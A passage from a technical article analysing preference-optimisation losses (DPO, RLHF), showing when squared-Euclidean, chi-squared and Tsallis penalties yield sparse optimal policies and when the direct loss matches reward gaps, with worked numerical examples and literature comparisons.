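| 2 | (0.850, 0.150, 0) | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| True reward gap | | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

At $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy always answers A, and C scores higher than B even though B has the higher reward. The probabilities of B and C have both fallen to zero, and B scores lower because its probability started higher.

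A developer could not detect this from the value of the loss. Under KL, a response with zero probability has a score of minus infinity, and the loss is infinite if labellers preferred it to a response with positive probability. Under the squared-Euclidean penalty, its score is $-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, which is finite. Exact zeros do cause a visible problem when training a sparsemax classifier by maximum likelihood. Martins and Astudillo point out that a single correct label with probability zero makes the likelihood of the whole dataset zero, so they designed a separate loss. This problem does not arise with the preference loss, because it takes the logarithm of the probability of a choice between two responses, which stays positive under the squared-Euclidean penalty.

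The zero also changes which policy training finds. With plenty of comparisons from people who follow Bradley-Terry, the loss is lowest when every margin equals the true reward gap. At $\beta = 4$ no policy can achieve this, because the probabilities would have to be (0.75, 0.3, −0.05) and one of them is negative. The policy that minimises the loss then depends on which pairs the labellers compared. If they compared all three pairs equally often, it is about (0.719, 0.281, 0). If they compared C equally often with A and B but never compared A with B, it is about (0.705, 0.295, 0). Neither is the RLHF optimum of (0.725, 0.275, 0). At $\beta = 10$, both sets of comparisons lead to the correct policy, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

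This is a counterexample to Theorem 8.3 as Mohri and Zhong state it. It meets the theorem's assumptions, but the RLHF objective and the ranking loss have different solutions. The two policies differ only slightly here, but under the theorem they should be identical.

### How strong the penalty has to be

The formula for the optimum shows when an interior solution exists. Every probability it produces must be positive, so every response must satisfy

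$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) > \frac{\bar r - r(y)}{\beta}.$$

If every response passes, the formula gives a valid policy that meets the conditions for an optimum, and this optimum is unique because the objective is strictly concave. Responses with above-average rewards always pass. In the example the average reward is 1, so C passes if $0.2 > 1/\beta$, that is, if $\beta > 5$. At $\beta = 5$, C's probability and multiplier are both zero, so the scores still give the right gaps.

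The average $\bar r$ is an unweighted mean over all possible responses, so a response the model would almost never produce counts as much as a common one.

The condition is easy to meet when there are only a few options. Suppose a multiple-choice question has four answers, each with a reference probability of 0.25, and the correct answer has reward 1 while the others have reward 0. The mean reward is 0.25, so each wrong answer is 0.25 below it, and any $\beta$ above 1 meets the condition. With $\beta = 2$, the optimal policy gives the correct answer a probability of 0.625 and each wrong answer 0.125.

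For a fixed $\beta$, though, only some rewards meet the condition. The scores are differences between probabilities, so they can't represent reward gaps beyond a certain size. Rafailov and colleagues' result that a policy can represent any reward, up to a constant for each prompt, therefore has no equivalent for the squared-Euclidean penalty.

### Why this is hopeless for whole texts

A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5 given the tokens before it, has probability $0.5^{100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. If its reward is 1 below the mean, the interior condition requires $\beta$ above $1.3 \times 10^{30}$.

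Other responses would need an even stronger penalty. Of the roughly $10^{470}$ possible responses of this length, at least one must have a probability of $10^{-470}$ or less. If its reward is 1 below the mean, $\beta$ has to be above $10^{470}$. The derivation would then be valid, but training would be useless because even a response with a reward 10 above the mean would gain less than $10^{-469}$ in probability.

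An ordinary $\beta$ creates the opposite problem. The reference probabilities are so small that $z$ is almost exactly $r/\beta$. No probability can exceed 1, so the threshold can't be more than 1 below the largest entry of $z$. Every response whose reward is more than about $\beta$ below the best one therefore gets probability zero. *Beyond Reverse KL* uses $\beta = 0.1$ in its experiments with film reviews. With a squared-Euclidean penalty of that strength, the optimal policy would use only responses within about 0.1 of the highest possible reward, and the reference would have almost no influence on which ones.

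The penalty also does little to keep the policy near familiar text. Suppose the reference spreads its probability thinly over a huge number of responses. The table compares the penalties for three policies that move away from it completely. "Random" means a string of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 1/50,000 under the reference.

| New policy | Half squared Euclidean | KL |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same fluent response | about $0.5\beta$ | about $69\beta$ |
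| Always the same random string | about $0.5\beta$ | about $1{,}082\beta$ |
| One of a million random strings, equally often | about $0.0000005\beta$ | about $1{,}068\beta$ |

The squared-Euclidean penalty is the same for a fluent response and a random string, and it nearly disappears when the policy spreads its probability over many random strings. Developers use a penalty partly to keep the policy away from unfamiliar responses, where the reward model is unreliable, and this penalty wouldn't do that.

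Training on the direct loss would have two further difficulties, the first of which is that the margin is bounded. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so when the reference probabilities are tiny, the margin can't go beyond about $\beta$ in either direction. With $\beta = 0.1$, the highest possible preference probability is $\sigma(0.1)$, or 52.5%, and the loss on a pair starts at 0.693 and can't fall below 0.644. Reaching these limits would require the model to give the preferred response word for word every time. An 88% preference, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2, would require $\beta$ to be at least about 2. DPO has no such limit, because the log-ratio of a rejected response can fall indefinitely.

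The second difficulty is that the gradients vanish. The gradient of the margin with respect to the model's weights $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta u = \beta\Big[\pi_\theta(y_w)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \pi_\theta(y_l)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\Big].$$

The squared-Euclidean loss multiplies the gradients of the two log-probabilities by $\pi_\theta(y_w)$ and $\pi_\theta(y_l)$, which DPO does not do. These factors are around $10^{-30}$ for a 100-token response, so the updates are negligible. At the same average probability per token, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability of a response longer than about 150 tokens to zero.

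Scaling up the loss wouldn't solve this, because the factors vary so much between responses. If each token has a probability of 0.5, the factor for a 50-token response is about $10^{15}$ times the factor for a 100-token response. In a pair with one of each, training would in effect adjust only the shorter one, whether or not labellers preferred it.

Penalties based on probability ratios, including chi-squared, avoid these numerical problems, although chi-squared can still set probabilities to zero.

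### Which penalties guarantee an interior solution

The logarithm that keeps probabilities above zero in KL's solution also distinguishes softmax from sparsemax. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019), a paper on attention mechanisms that can ignore some words completely, derives softmax from a condition containing $\log p_i$. The condition for sparsemax contains $p_i$ itself, which is defined at zero.

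*Beyond Reverse KL* proves in Theorem 1 that, for f-divergences, the reward equals $\beta f'(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a shared constant. The theorem assumes that the reference gives every response a positive probability, that $f'$ is invertible, and that zero lies outside the domain of $f'$. Under the last assumption, a response with zero probability can't satisfy the equation with multipliers, so every $\alpha(y)$ must be zero.

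The theorem gives a sufficient condition, and its proof assumes that the optimum satisfies the equation even where $f'$ is undefined. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, fill this gap with a necessary and sufficient condition. They call a function $f$ "DPO-inducing" if substituting any optimal policy of the penalised problem into the Bradley-Terry model gives the direct loss with scores $f'(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. They prove that $f$ is DPO-inducing exactly when it is "interior-inducing", meaning that every optimal policy gives every response a positive probability, for any reward, any reference policy and any positive $\beta$.

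The practical test looks at the slope of $f$ near zero. If $f$ is continuous on $[0, \infty)$ and continuously differentiable on $(0, \infty)$, and if $f'(t)$ has a limit as $t$ approaches zero, then $f$ is DPO-inducing exactly when

$$\lim_{t \to 0^+} f'(t) = -\infty.$$

The limit can fail to exist if the slope keeps oscillating near zero. Pipano and colleagues give a more general theorem that covers such cases. If $f(0) = \infty$, $f$ always passes. If $f(0)$ is finite, $f$ passes exactly when the ratio $(f(t) - f(0))/t$ has no lower bound as $t$ approaches zero.

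To prove that the condition is sufficient, they suppose that an optimal policy gives response $i$ zero probability and some other response $j$ a positive one. They then move a small amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from $j$ to $i$. Per unit of probability moved, the objective changes by approximately

$$r_i - r_j + \beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_{\text{ref},j}}\right) - \beta\, \frac{f(t) - f(0)}{t}, \qquad t = \frac{\varepsilon}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}}.$$

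The first three terms are fixed. If the fraction in the last term has no lower bound as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, some small $\varepsilon$ makes the whole expression positive. That change would improve the policy, so the policy wasn't optimal.

For the other direction, Pipano and colleagues construct a case that fails. The reference policy gives all responses equal probability, and one response has a large reward while the others have zero. If the fraction has a lower bound, a large enough reward makes it worthwhile to move all the probability to that one response.

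We can apply the test to the derivatives that *Beyond Reverse KL* lists:

| Penalty | $f'(t)$ | Limit as $t \to 0$ | Interior solution guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $\log t + 1$ | $-\infty$ | Yes |
| Forward KL | $-1/t$ | $-\infty$ | Yes |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\log(2t/(1+t))$ | $-\infty$ | Yes |
| α-divergence, $0 < \alpha < 1$ | $(1 - t^{-\alpha})/\alpha$ | $-\infty$ | Yes |
| Chi-squared | $2(t - 1)$ | $-2$ | No |

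The α-divergences in this list lie between KL, at $\alpha = 0$, and forward KL, at $\alpha = 1$. Total variation is not in the list because its $f$ has a kink at $t = 1$, which violates the test's smoothness assumption.

Squared Euclidean distance isn't an f-divergence, so Pipano and colleagues' result doesn't cover it directly. But the same argument works for any Bregman divergence whose $\psi$ is a sum of separate terms, $\psi(\pi) = \sum_y \varphi(\pi(y))$, with $\varphi$ convex and smooth. The solution is guaranteed to be interior if $\varphi'(t)$ tends to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero. KL meets this condition because $\varphi'(t) = \log t + 1$. The squared-Euclidean penalty takes $\psi$ to be half the squared norm, so $\varphi'(t) = t$ tends to zero and an interior solution isn't guaranteed.

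### A correct loss can still have several solutions

Pipano and colleagues' condition doesn't require $f$ to be convex, which widens the choice of penalties. Their proposed method uses $f(t) = \tfrac12 (\log t)^2$, which meets the condition because its derivative, $(\log t)/t$, tends to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero. However, $f'$ isn't invertible, because it rises until $t = e$ and then falls. A response whose probability has doubled therefore gets the same score, about 0.347, as one whose probability has quadrupled.

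As a result, several policies can fit the same preferences equally well. Suppose the reference is (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the first two responses have equal rewards, and the third has a reward lower by $1.733\beta$. The policies (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and approximately (0.299, 0.299, 0.402) all have scores that match the reward gaps, so all three minimise the direct loss under Bradley-Terry preferences. But the third policy does slightly worse than the other two on the RLHF objective, so it isn't optimal.

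The DPO-inducing property therefore guarantees that an optimal policy has the right margins, but not that a policy with the right margins is optimal. If $f$ is strictly convex, the converse also holds, because the scores rise with the probability ratio and only one policy can have a given set of margins over all the responses. Theorem 1 in *Beyond Reverse KL* avoids this difficulty by requiring $f'$ to be invertible.

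### Failure for some rewards is not failure for all

A penalty that fails the test can still work in particular cases, because passing requires it to work for every reward, every reference policy and every $\beta$. For example, with rewards (2, 1, 0), the squared-Euclidean penalty fails at $\beta = 4$ but works at $\beta = 10$.

In the abstract of the version published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, Pipano and colleagues describe the condition more broadly, writing that it "precisely characterizes when the RLHF problem remains tractable". In the main text they add that without the infinite limit, "the optimization problem will become intractable". This is stronger than what they prove, because their proof constructs one reward for which the derivation breaks down and doesn't rule out that it works for others.

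With a squared-Euclidean penalty, if there are finitely many responses, with finite rewards and positive reference probabilities, the solution is interior whenever $\beta$ is large enough. At a fixed $\beta$, it is also interior if the rewards are close enough together. When the responses are whole texts, however, the required $\beta$ is extremely large.

Zeros in the optimal policy affect only some pairs. If both responses have positive probability, their margin equals the reward gap, as it did for A and B at $\beta = 4$. If only the rejected response has zero probability, the true gap is the margin plus that response's nonnegative multiplier, so the margin can be too small but never too large. If both have zero probability, the margin can have the wrong sign.

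A penalty that fails the test can easily be fixed by adding some KL. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) does this with chi-squared and notes that the KL term is still important, even though the chi-squared term is larger. Adding KL to squared Euclidean distance would also guarantee an interior solution, because the logarithm in the combined score tends to minus infinity as a response's probability approaches zero. But as long as every response stays as improbable as a typical 100-token text, the squared-Euclidean part of the score is around $10^{-30}$, and the combined loss would be practically the same as DPO.

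## How do Tsallis penalties connect KL and squared-Euclidean distance, and which make a policy sparse?

Tsallis entropy has an adjustable index $q$. It equals Shannon entropy at $q = 1$ and depends only on the sum of the squared probabilities at $q = 2$, so penalties built from it include both KL and squared Euclidean distance. The optimal policy can be sparse, giving some responses a probability of exactly zero, only if $q$ is above 1.

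### The entropy and its index

The physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed this entropy in 1988 for systems that standard statistical mechanics describes badly, such as gases whose particles interact over long distances. In a review of its uses in AI, da Costa and Modenesi (2026), in *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence*, define it as

$$S_q(\pi) = k\, \frac{1 - \sum_y \pi(y)^q}{q - 1},$$

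where $k$ is a positive constant that sets the scale. The power $q$ determines how much rare responses count. At $q = 2$, a response with probability 0.5 contributes 0.25 to the sum, and a response with probability 0.01 contributes only 0.0001.

Setting $k = 1/q$ gives the usual form of both special cases. As $q$ approaches 1, the formula approaches Shannon entropy, and at $q = 2$ it equals $\tfrac12\big(1 - \sum_y \pi(y)^2\big)$. For the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the entropy is 1.030 at $q = 1$, 0.524 at $q = 1.5$ and 0.310 at $q = 2$.

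A Bregman penalty needs a convex function, so we take the negative of the entropy:

$$\psi_q(\pi) = \frac{\sum_y \pi(y)^q - 1}{q(q-1)}.$$

At $q = 2$ this is half the squared length of the probability vector, minus one half. The constant cancels in the Bregman divergence, so the divergence is half the squared Euclidean distance.

The last two rows of Mohri and Zhong's table therefore overlap. "Squared $L_2$ norm" and "Tsallis entropy" are the same regulariser at $q = 2$, apart from scale and a constant, just as "Shannon entropy" and "Tsallis entropy" are the same at $q = 1$. If the regulariser determined the loss, the Tsallis loss $\Phi_q$ would have to be logistic at $q = 1$ and IPO's squared loss at $q = 2$. The label "Sparsemax" suggests a different loss, because Martins and Astudillo's sparsemax loss is zero for large margins, while IPO's loss keeps growing there.

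### Four ways of numbering the same family

Papers on this family number it differently, and a statement such as "$q < 1$ gives sparse policies" can be right in one paper and wrong in another. Most work on Tsallis entropy in reinforcement learning uses the index above. Zhu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *q-Exponential Family For Policy Optimization*, instead take $q$ from the formula for the policy, which reverses the direction. *Beyond Reverse KL* uses a parameter $\alpha$ that is 0 for KL and 1 for forward KL. *f-PO* (2024) also has an $\alpha$, but with KL at 1 and forward KL at 0. (*f-PO* uses its divergence to measure how far the trained policy is from the optimal one, so the divergence isn't a penalty for leaving the reference.)

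| Source | Parameter | Value for KL or softmax | Value for the quadratic case | Tsallis index $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on Tsallis entropy | $q$ | 1 | 2 | The same |
| Zhu and colleagues | $q$ | 1 | 0 | 2 minus their $q$ |
| *Beyond Reverse KL* | $\alpha$ | 0 | −1 | $1 - \alpha$ |
| *f-PO* | $\alpha$ | 1 | 2 | $\alpha$ |

*Beyond Reverse KL* defines its α-divergences only for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which excludes the quadratic case. From here on, $q$ means the index of the entropy.

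### Two ways of bringing in the reference

Tsallis entropy is a function of one distribution, so it must be extended to serve as an RLHF penalty, which compares two. Two natural extensions exist, and they agree only at $q = 1$.

The Bregman form takes the gradient of $\psi_q$ at the new policy and subtracts its gradient at the reference. The resulting score is

$$h(y) = \frac{\pi(y)^{q-1} - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{q-1}}{q-1}.$$

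The ratio form puts the probability ratio into the power instead. The penalty is then an f-divergence:

$$D_q(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{\sum_y \pi(y)^q\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-q} - 1}{q(q-1)}, \qquad h(y) = \frac{\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)^{q-1} - 1}{q-1}.$$

Substituting $q = 1 - \alpha$ into this score gives $(1 - t^{-\alpha})/\alpha$, where $t$ is the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This is the derivative that *Beyond Reverse KL* lists for its α-divergences. Several familiar penalties are members of one form or the other:

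| $q$ | Ratio form | Ratio score | Bregman form | Bregman score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Forward KL | $1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ | Itakura-Saito | $1/\pi_{\text{ref}} - 1/\pi$ |
| 1/2 | Twice squared Hellinger | $2\big(1 - \sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi}\big)$ | (no common name) | $2\big(1/\sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - 1/\sqrt{\pi}\big)$ |
| 1 | KL | $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | KL | $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
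| 2 | Half chi-squared | $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} - 1$ | Half squared Euclidean | $\pi - \pi_{\text{ref}}$ |

(The values at $q = 0$ and $q = 1$ are limits, because the general formulas for the penalties divide by zero there.)

People use the name "Tsallis divergence" for both the Bregman form and the ratio form. Mohri and Zhong's table lists it under Bregman divergences, so they must mean the Bregman form. *DPO Unchained* (2025), a paper that rebuilds DPO from theories of human choice, gives an argument for preferring that form. It treats the penalty as the regret of a proper loss. A loss is proper if a forecaster minimises its expected value by reporting the true distribution, and the regret is the extra loss from reporting a different one. The paper proves that such a penalty must be a Bregman divergence. Its motivation is that RLHF often runs in several rounds, and the policy from one round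 should be the best starting point for the next, whatever the rewards. The requirement of a proper loss rules out the ratio form. The motivation alone doesn't, because the ratio form is an f-divergence, which is also smallest when the two policies are equal.

For language models there is a practical reason to prefer the ratio form. The two scores differ by a simple factor:

$$h_{\text{Bregman}}(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{q-1}\, h_{\text{ratio}}(y).$$

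Suppose $q = 1.5$ and a response's probability doubles. The ratio score is 0.83 whatever the starting probability, but the Bregman score is 0.26 if the probability started at 0.1 and 0.026 if it started at 0.001.

For whole texts, the factor causes problems even when $q$ is only slightly above 1. In the Bregman form, the gradient of each response's score is $\pi^{q-1}$ times DPO's gradient. If each token again has probability 0.5, then at $q = 1.1$ this multiplier is about 0.031 for a 50-token response and 0.001 for a 100-token response, so the shorter response gets 32 times the weight. In the ratio form, the multiplier is $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{q-1}$, which equals 1 for every response at the start of training.

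### The optimal policy is a truncated power

We can find the optimal policy with the same recipe as before, by setting the reward equal to $\beta h + \lambda$ and solving for $\pi$. In the ratio form this gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left[1 + (q-1)\,\frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right]_+^{1/(q-1)},$$

and in the Bregman form

$$\pi^*(y) = \left[\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{q-1} + (q-1)\,\frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right]_+^{1/(q-1)}.$$

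The subscript + means that negative values in the bracket are set to zero, and $\lambda$ again makes the probabilities sum to one. As $q$ approaches 1, both formulas become KL's exponential. At $q = 2$, the second formula is the sparsemax projection.

When $q$ is above 1, the exponent is positive, and a response has zero probability if its reward is low enough to make the bracket zero or negative. When $q$ is below 1, the exponent is negative, and the probability would grow without limit as the bracket approached zero. The constant $\lambda$ must therefore make every bracket positive, so every response has some probability.

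The scores lead to the same conclusion. As a response's probability approaches zero, its ratio score approaches $-1/(q-1)$ if $q > 1$ and minus infinity if $q \le 1$. By Pipano and colleagues' test, only penalties with $q \le 1$ guarantee an interior solution, so only those penalties make the direct loss valid for every reward and penalty strength.

These formulas also explain the reversed numbering in Zhu and colleagues' paper. The ratio form multiplies the reference by a function that physicists call the q-exponential:

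$$\exp_p(x) = \big[1 + (1-p)\,x\big]_+^{1/(1-p)}, \qquad p = 2 - q.$$

An entropy with index 2 therefore goes with a q-exponential of index 0. Da Costa and Modenesi correctly describe entropies with $q$ above 1 as favouring sparsity, and correctly show that the q-exponential is cut off at zero for $q$ below 1. In their derivation from physics, the entropy and the exponential have the same index because they average energies under a reweighted distribution proportional to $\pi^q$. RLHF averages rewards under the policy itself, so an entropy with index $q$ goes with an exponential of index $2 - q$. Da Costa and Modenesi warn that mixing such conventions is a common source of inconsistency.

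The next table returns to the three responses with reference probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and rewards (2, 1, 0), with $\beta = 1$.

| $q$ | Optimal policy, ratio form | Optimal policy, Bregman form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.746, 0.180, 0.075) | (0.600, 0.250, 0.150) |
| 0.5 | (0.764, 0.175, 0.061) | (0.672, 0.220, 0.108) |
| 1 | (0.784, 0.173, 0.042) | (0.784, 0.173, 0.042) |
| 1.5 | (0.807, 0.178, 0.015) | (0.912, 0.088, 0) |
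| 2 | (0.8125, 0.1875, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

The third response, C, loses probability steadily as $q$ rises. In the ratio form, its probability reaches zero between $q = 1.5$ and $q = 2$. In the Bregman form, it is already zero at $q = 1.5$.

The choice of $q$ matters much less when the penalty is strong. With $\beta = 10$, the ratio form gives the policy (0.534, 0.290, 0.176) at $q = 0$ and (0.535, 0.291, 0.174) at $q = 2$. All members of the ratio form penalise small departures from the reference almost equally, and they differ noticeably only when some probabilities change by a large factor.

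### How weak the penalty must be to produce zeros

When $q$ is above 1, a policy can give some actions zero probability, but it doesn't have to. *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yang and Zhang, 2019) studies agents that receive an entropy bonus in addition to their reward. It proves that no action gets zero probability if the bonus per unit of added probability becomes infinite as the action's probability approaches zero. This covers Shannon entropy and Tsallis entropy with $q$ between 0 and 1. For $q$ above 1 this marginal bonus stays finite, and whether any actions get zero probability depends on the weight on the entropy. The policy concentrates on a single action in each state as the weight shrinks towards zero, while a growing weight moves it towards equal probabilities for all actions, with no zeros.

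When $q$ is above 1, the ratio form gives a response zero probability if its reward is at least $\beta/(q-1)$ below $\lambda$, however rare the response is under the reference policy. In the Bregman form, the required gap is $\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{q-1}/(q-1)$, so rare responses get zero probability at a much smaller gap.

To find the smallest $\beta$ that keeps every response in the ratio form, suppose that the response with the lowest reward, $r_{\min}$, is exactly at the cut-off. The formula for $\pi^*$ then gives the other probabilities. If they add up to less than one, $\lambda$ has to fall, and the worst response gains some probability. The solution is therefore interior exactly when

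$$\beta > (q-1)\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(r(y) - r_{\min})^{1/(q-1)}\big]\Big)^{q-1}.$$

For half chi-squared, at $q = 2$, this simplifies to

$$\beta > \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(y)] - r_{\min}.$$

The penalty strength has to exceed the gap between the average reward under the reference and the lowest reward. In the example the average is 1.3 and the lowest reward is 0, so $\beta$ has to be above 1.3. At $\beta = 2$ the optimal policy is (0.675, 0.255, 0.070), and the direct loss works. The corresponding limit is about 0.76 at $q = 1.5$, and for the squared-Euclidean penalty it was 5. (With the definition of chi-squared in *Beyond Reverse KL*, which is twice as large, the required $\beta$ is half as large.)

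This condition is much milder than the squared-Euclidean one because it doesn't depend on the reference probability of any individual text. If the rewards of all possible texts lie between 0 and 1, any $\beta$ above 1 gives an interior solution, no matter how many texts there are or how unlikely some are.

Even so, ordinary settings can break the milder condition. Suppose the average reward under the reference is 0.5, the lowest reward is 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimal policy under half chi-squared gives zero probability to every response with a reward below 0.4, and perhaps to some above it. The direct loss can produce incorrect reward gaps for those responses.

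### Sparse policies in reinforcement learning

Interest in sparse policies came from robotics and control, several years before DPO. *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization* (Lee, Choi and Oh, 2017) addresses a problem with softmax policies. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards on the way. Its best policy usually picks one action in each state, which is a weakness if that action becomes unavailable. A self-driving car that has learned several good routes, by contrast, can switch when an accident blocks one. Adding Shannon entropy to the reward keeps alternatives open, but the resulting softmax policy gives every action some probability, including very bad ones. When there are many bad actions, their total probability can become large.

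Lee and colleagues replaced the Shannon bonus with $\tfrac12(1 - \pi(a \mid s))$ for choosing action $a$ in state $s$. The average of this bonus under the policy is the Tsallis entropy with $q = 2$ and $k = \tfrac12$. The optimal policy applies sparsemax to the long-term values of the actions, so only actions with high enough values get nonzero probability.

This early work has no reference policy, but a Tsallis entropy bonus has the same effect as a Bregman penalty for distance from a uniform policy, which gives all actions equal probability. With a uniform reference, the Bregman and ratio forms differ only by a constant factor, so the distinction between them didn't arise.

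Lee and colleagues also bounded how much reward the agent can lose because of the entropy bonus. Nachum, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs*, set their bound beside the one for Shannon entropy. If $\beta$ is the weight of the bonus, $\gamma$ is the discount factor for future rewards and $n$ is the number of actions, the largest possible losses are

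$$\text{Shannon: } \frac{\beta}{1-\gamma} \log n, \qquad \text{Tsallis, } q = 2\text{: } \frac{\beta}{1-\gamma} \cdot \frac{n-1}{2n}.$$

With 10 actions, the factors after $\beta/(1-\gamma)$ are 2.30 for Shannon entropy and 0.45 for Tsallis entropy at $q = 2$. With 50,000 actions, roughly the vocabulary of a language model, they are 10.8 and 0.50. This comparison overstates the advantage of Tsallis entropy. Each factor is the largest value that the entropy can take, so the same $\beta$ gives a much smaller bonus at $q = 2$. The bounds also describe only the worst case. In experiments, Lee and colleagues found that their method did better than softmax policies when they divided a continuous range of actions into many small steps.

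Nachum and colleagues encountered the same multiplier that causes trouble for direct preference losses. With Shannon entropy, a single equation links the policy to the value of each state, and any policy that satisfies it everywhere is optimal, so an algorithm can learn by reducing violations of the equation. At $q = 2$ the equation also needs the multiplier, a nonnegative term for each action that is zero for every action the policy uses. Nachum and colleagues keep this term, whereas the direct preference loss drops it. Even so, they prove only that a policy satisfying the equation is within $\beta/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimum. Their sparse algorithm still did better than the Shannon version on problems with many actions.

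Later research extended these ideas to continuous actions, such as the forces a robot applies to its joints. According to Zhu and colleagues, several of these papers derived a sparse target policy but then trained a Gaussian to imitate it, which gives every action some probability. Zhu and colleagues instead built policies directly from the q-exponential function and tested them in several existing algorithms. Heavy-tailed policies, which give extreme actions more probability than a Gaussian does, worked best overall. The entropy's index $q$ is below 1 for these policies, so they lie on the opposite side of KL from the sparse ones.

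Zhu and colleagues also describe a difficulty with learning sparse policies from recorded data. The current policy can give a recorded action zero probability, which leaves its log-probability undefined. Preference datasets also consist of recorded responses, so a sparse language model could face the same difficulty.

### Why a softmax language model never reaches zero

A language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities. Softmax uses the exponential function, which is positive for any finite logit, so every token and every response has a positive probability.

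A softmax model can only approach an optimal policy that gives some responses exactly zero probability, and its progress slows as those probabilities shrink. In the ratio form at $q = 2$, once a response has fallen to a thousandth of its reference probability, a given percentage reduction changes its score by only a thousandth as much as in DPO.

Tokens can still get zero probability when the model generates text. For example, *Beyond Reverse KL* uses nucleus sampling when measuring diversity, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. That rule acts after training and is unrelated to the penalty.

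A model could give some tokens a probability of exactly zero during training if sparsemax replaced softmax. *Hard Prompts Made Interpretable* (Choi, Bae and colleagues, 2024) makes this change for prompt tuning, the search for a short text that makes a fixed language model perform a task well. An earlier method, RLPrompt, built such prompts token by token using reinforcement learning with a Shannon entropy bonus, and the prompts often looked like nonsense. Choi and colleagues attribute this to errors in RLPrompt's estimates of each token's value. RLPrompt adjusts a vector of 768 numbers to fit the values of 50,272 tokens, so errors are unavoidable, and they are largest for unlikely tokens. It therefore greatly overestimates the value of some of these tokens, and softmax lets it keep trying them.

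Choi and colleagues keep only the 10,000 most likely tokens under an ordinary language model, then apply Tsallis entropy at $q = 2$ to those tokens. They report more natural prompts and better results than earlier methods on text classification, changing a text's style and finding prompts that describe an image. This shows that a sparse entropy can work with a language model's vocabulary, but the rewards came from the tasks, not from preference pairs.

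The entropy in that method applies to one token at a time. Applying it to whole responses is a different matter, because Tsallis entropy doesn't add up over tokens as Shannon entropy does. Da Costa and Modenesi give the rule for two independent choices $A$ and $B$ with $k = 1$:

$$S_q(A, B) = S_q(A) + S_q(B) + (1-q)\, S_q(A)\, S_q(B).$$

At $q = 2$, the Tsallis entropy (the quadratic entropy) is 0.5 for one fair coin toss, 0.75 for two, and within $10^{-30}$ of its upper limit of 1 for a hundred. For long texts, it is therefore almost the same whether the model's output is fairly or extremely varied. The Shannon entropy of a hundred tosses, by contrast, is a hundred times that of one.

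### Has anyone tuned a model on preferences with $q$ above 1?

Mohri and Zhong's table lists the obvious candidate, "Sparse-DPO", but the paper it cites for this, by Martins and Astudillo, contains no method for preferences. On preference datasets, Mohri and Zhong compare DPO, SimPO (a variant without a reference model) and their own method with adjustable margins.

The main tests in *Beyond Reverse KL* include no Tsallis penalty with $q$ above 1. They cover KL, forward KL and α-divergences with $\alpha = 0.3$, 0.5 and 0.7 ($q = 0.7$, 0.5 and 0.3), as well as Jensen-Shannon, which isn't a Tsallis penalty.

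Methods that do use chi-squared add KL to it. Liu and colleagues mention one such method in their survey and describe chi-squared as more aggressive regularisation than KL. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* also proposes a sum of the two, in which the chi-squared term is exactly the ratio form at $q = 2$. The paper claims that this term is always at least as large as the KL term, but this is incorrect because the nbsp;chi-squared term includes a factor of one half. For example, if a policy always gives a response that had probability 0.5 under the reference, the chi-squared term is 0.5 and the KL term is 0.69.

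Adding KL to a Tsallis penalty removes any sparsity, as it would for squared Euclidean distance. Li and colleagues prove a matching result for entropy bonuses, in which a regulariser that rules out zero probabilities on its own still does so when added to another with any positive weight.

No published method appears to tune a language model on preference pairs with a Tsallis penalty with $q$ above 1 as the only regulariser, although one may exist under another name.

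## What decides the shape of the loss, if the penalty does not?

The shape of the outer loss reflects an assumption about how often people prefer the higher-reward response for a given reward gap. The logistic loss suits people whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The squared loss suits people whose chance of picking the higher-reward response rises linearly with the gap. The hinge loss recovers only which response most people prefer.

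### The margin that minimises each loss

Suppose labellers prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\eta$. If the policy gives $y_1$ a margin of $u$ over $y_2$, the average loss over many comparisons of this pair is

$$\eta\, \Phi(u) + (1-\eta)\, \Phi(-u).$$

With enough data and a flexible enough model, training moves $u$ to the value that minimises this average.

For the logistic loss, the derivative is $\sigma(u) - \eta$, so the best margin is the log-odds of the preference:

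$$u = \log \frac{\eta}{1-\eta} = \operatorname{logit}(\eta).$$

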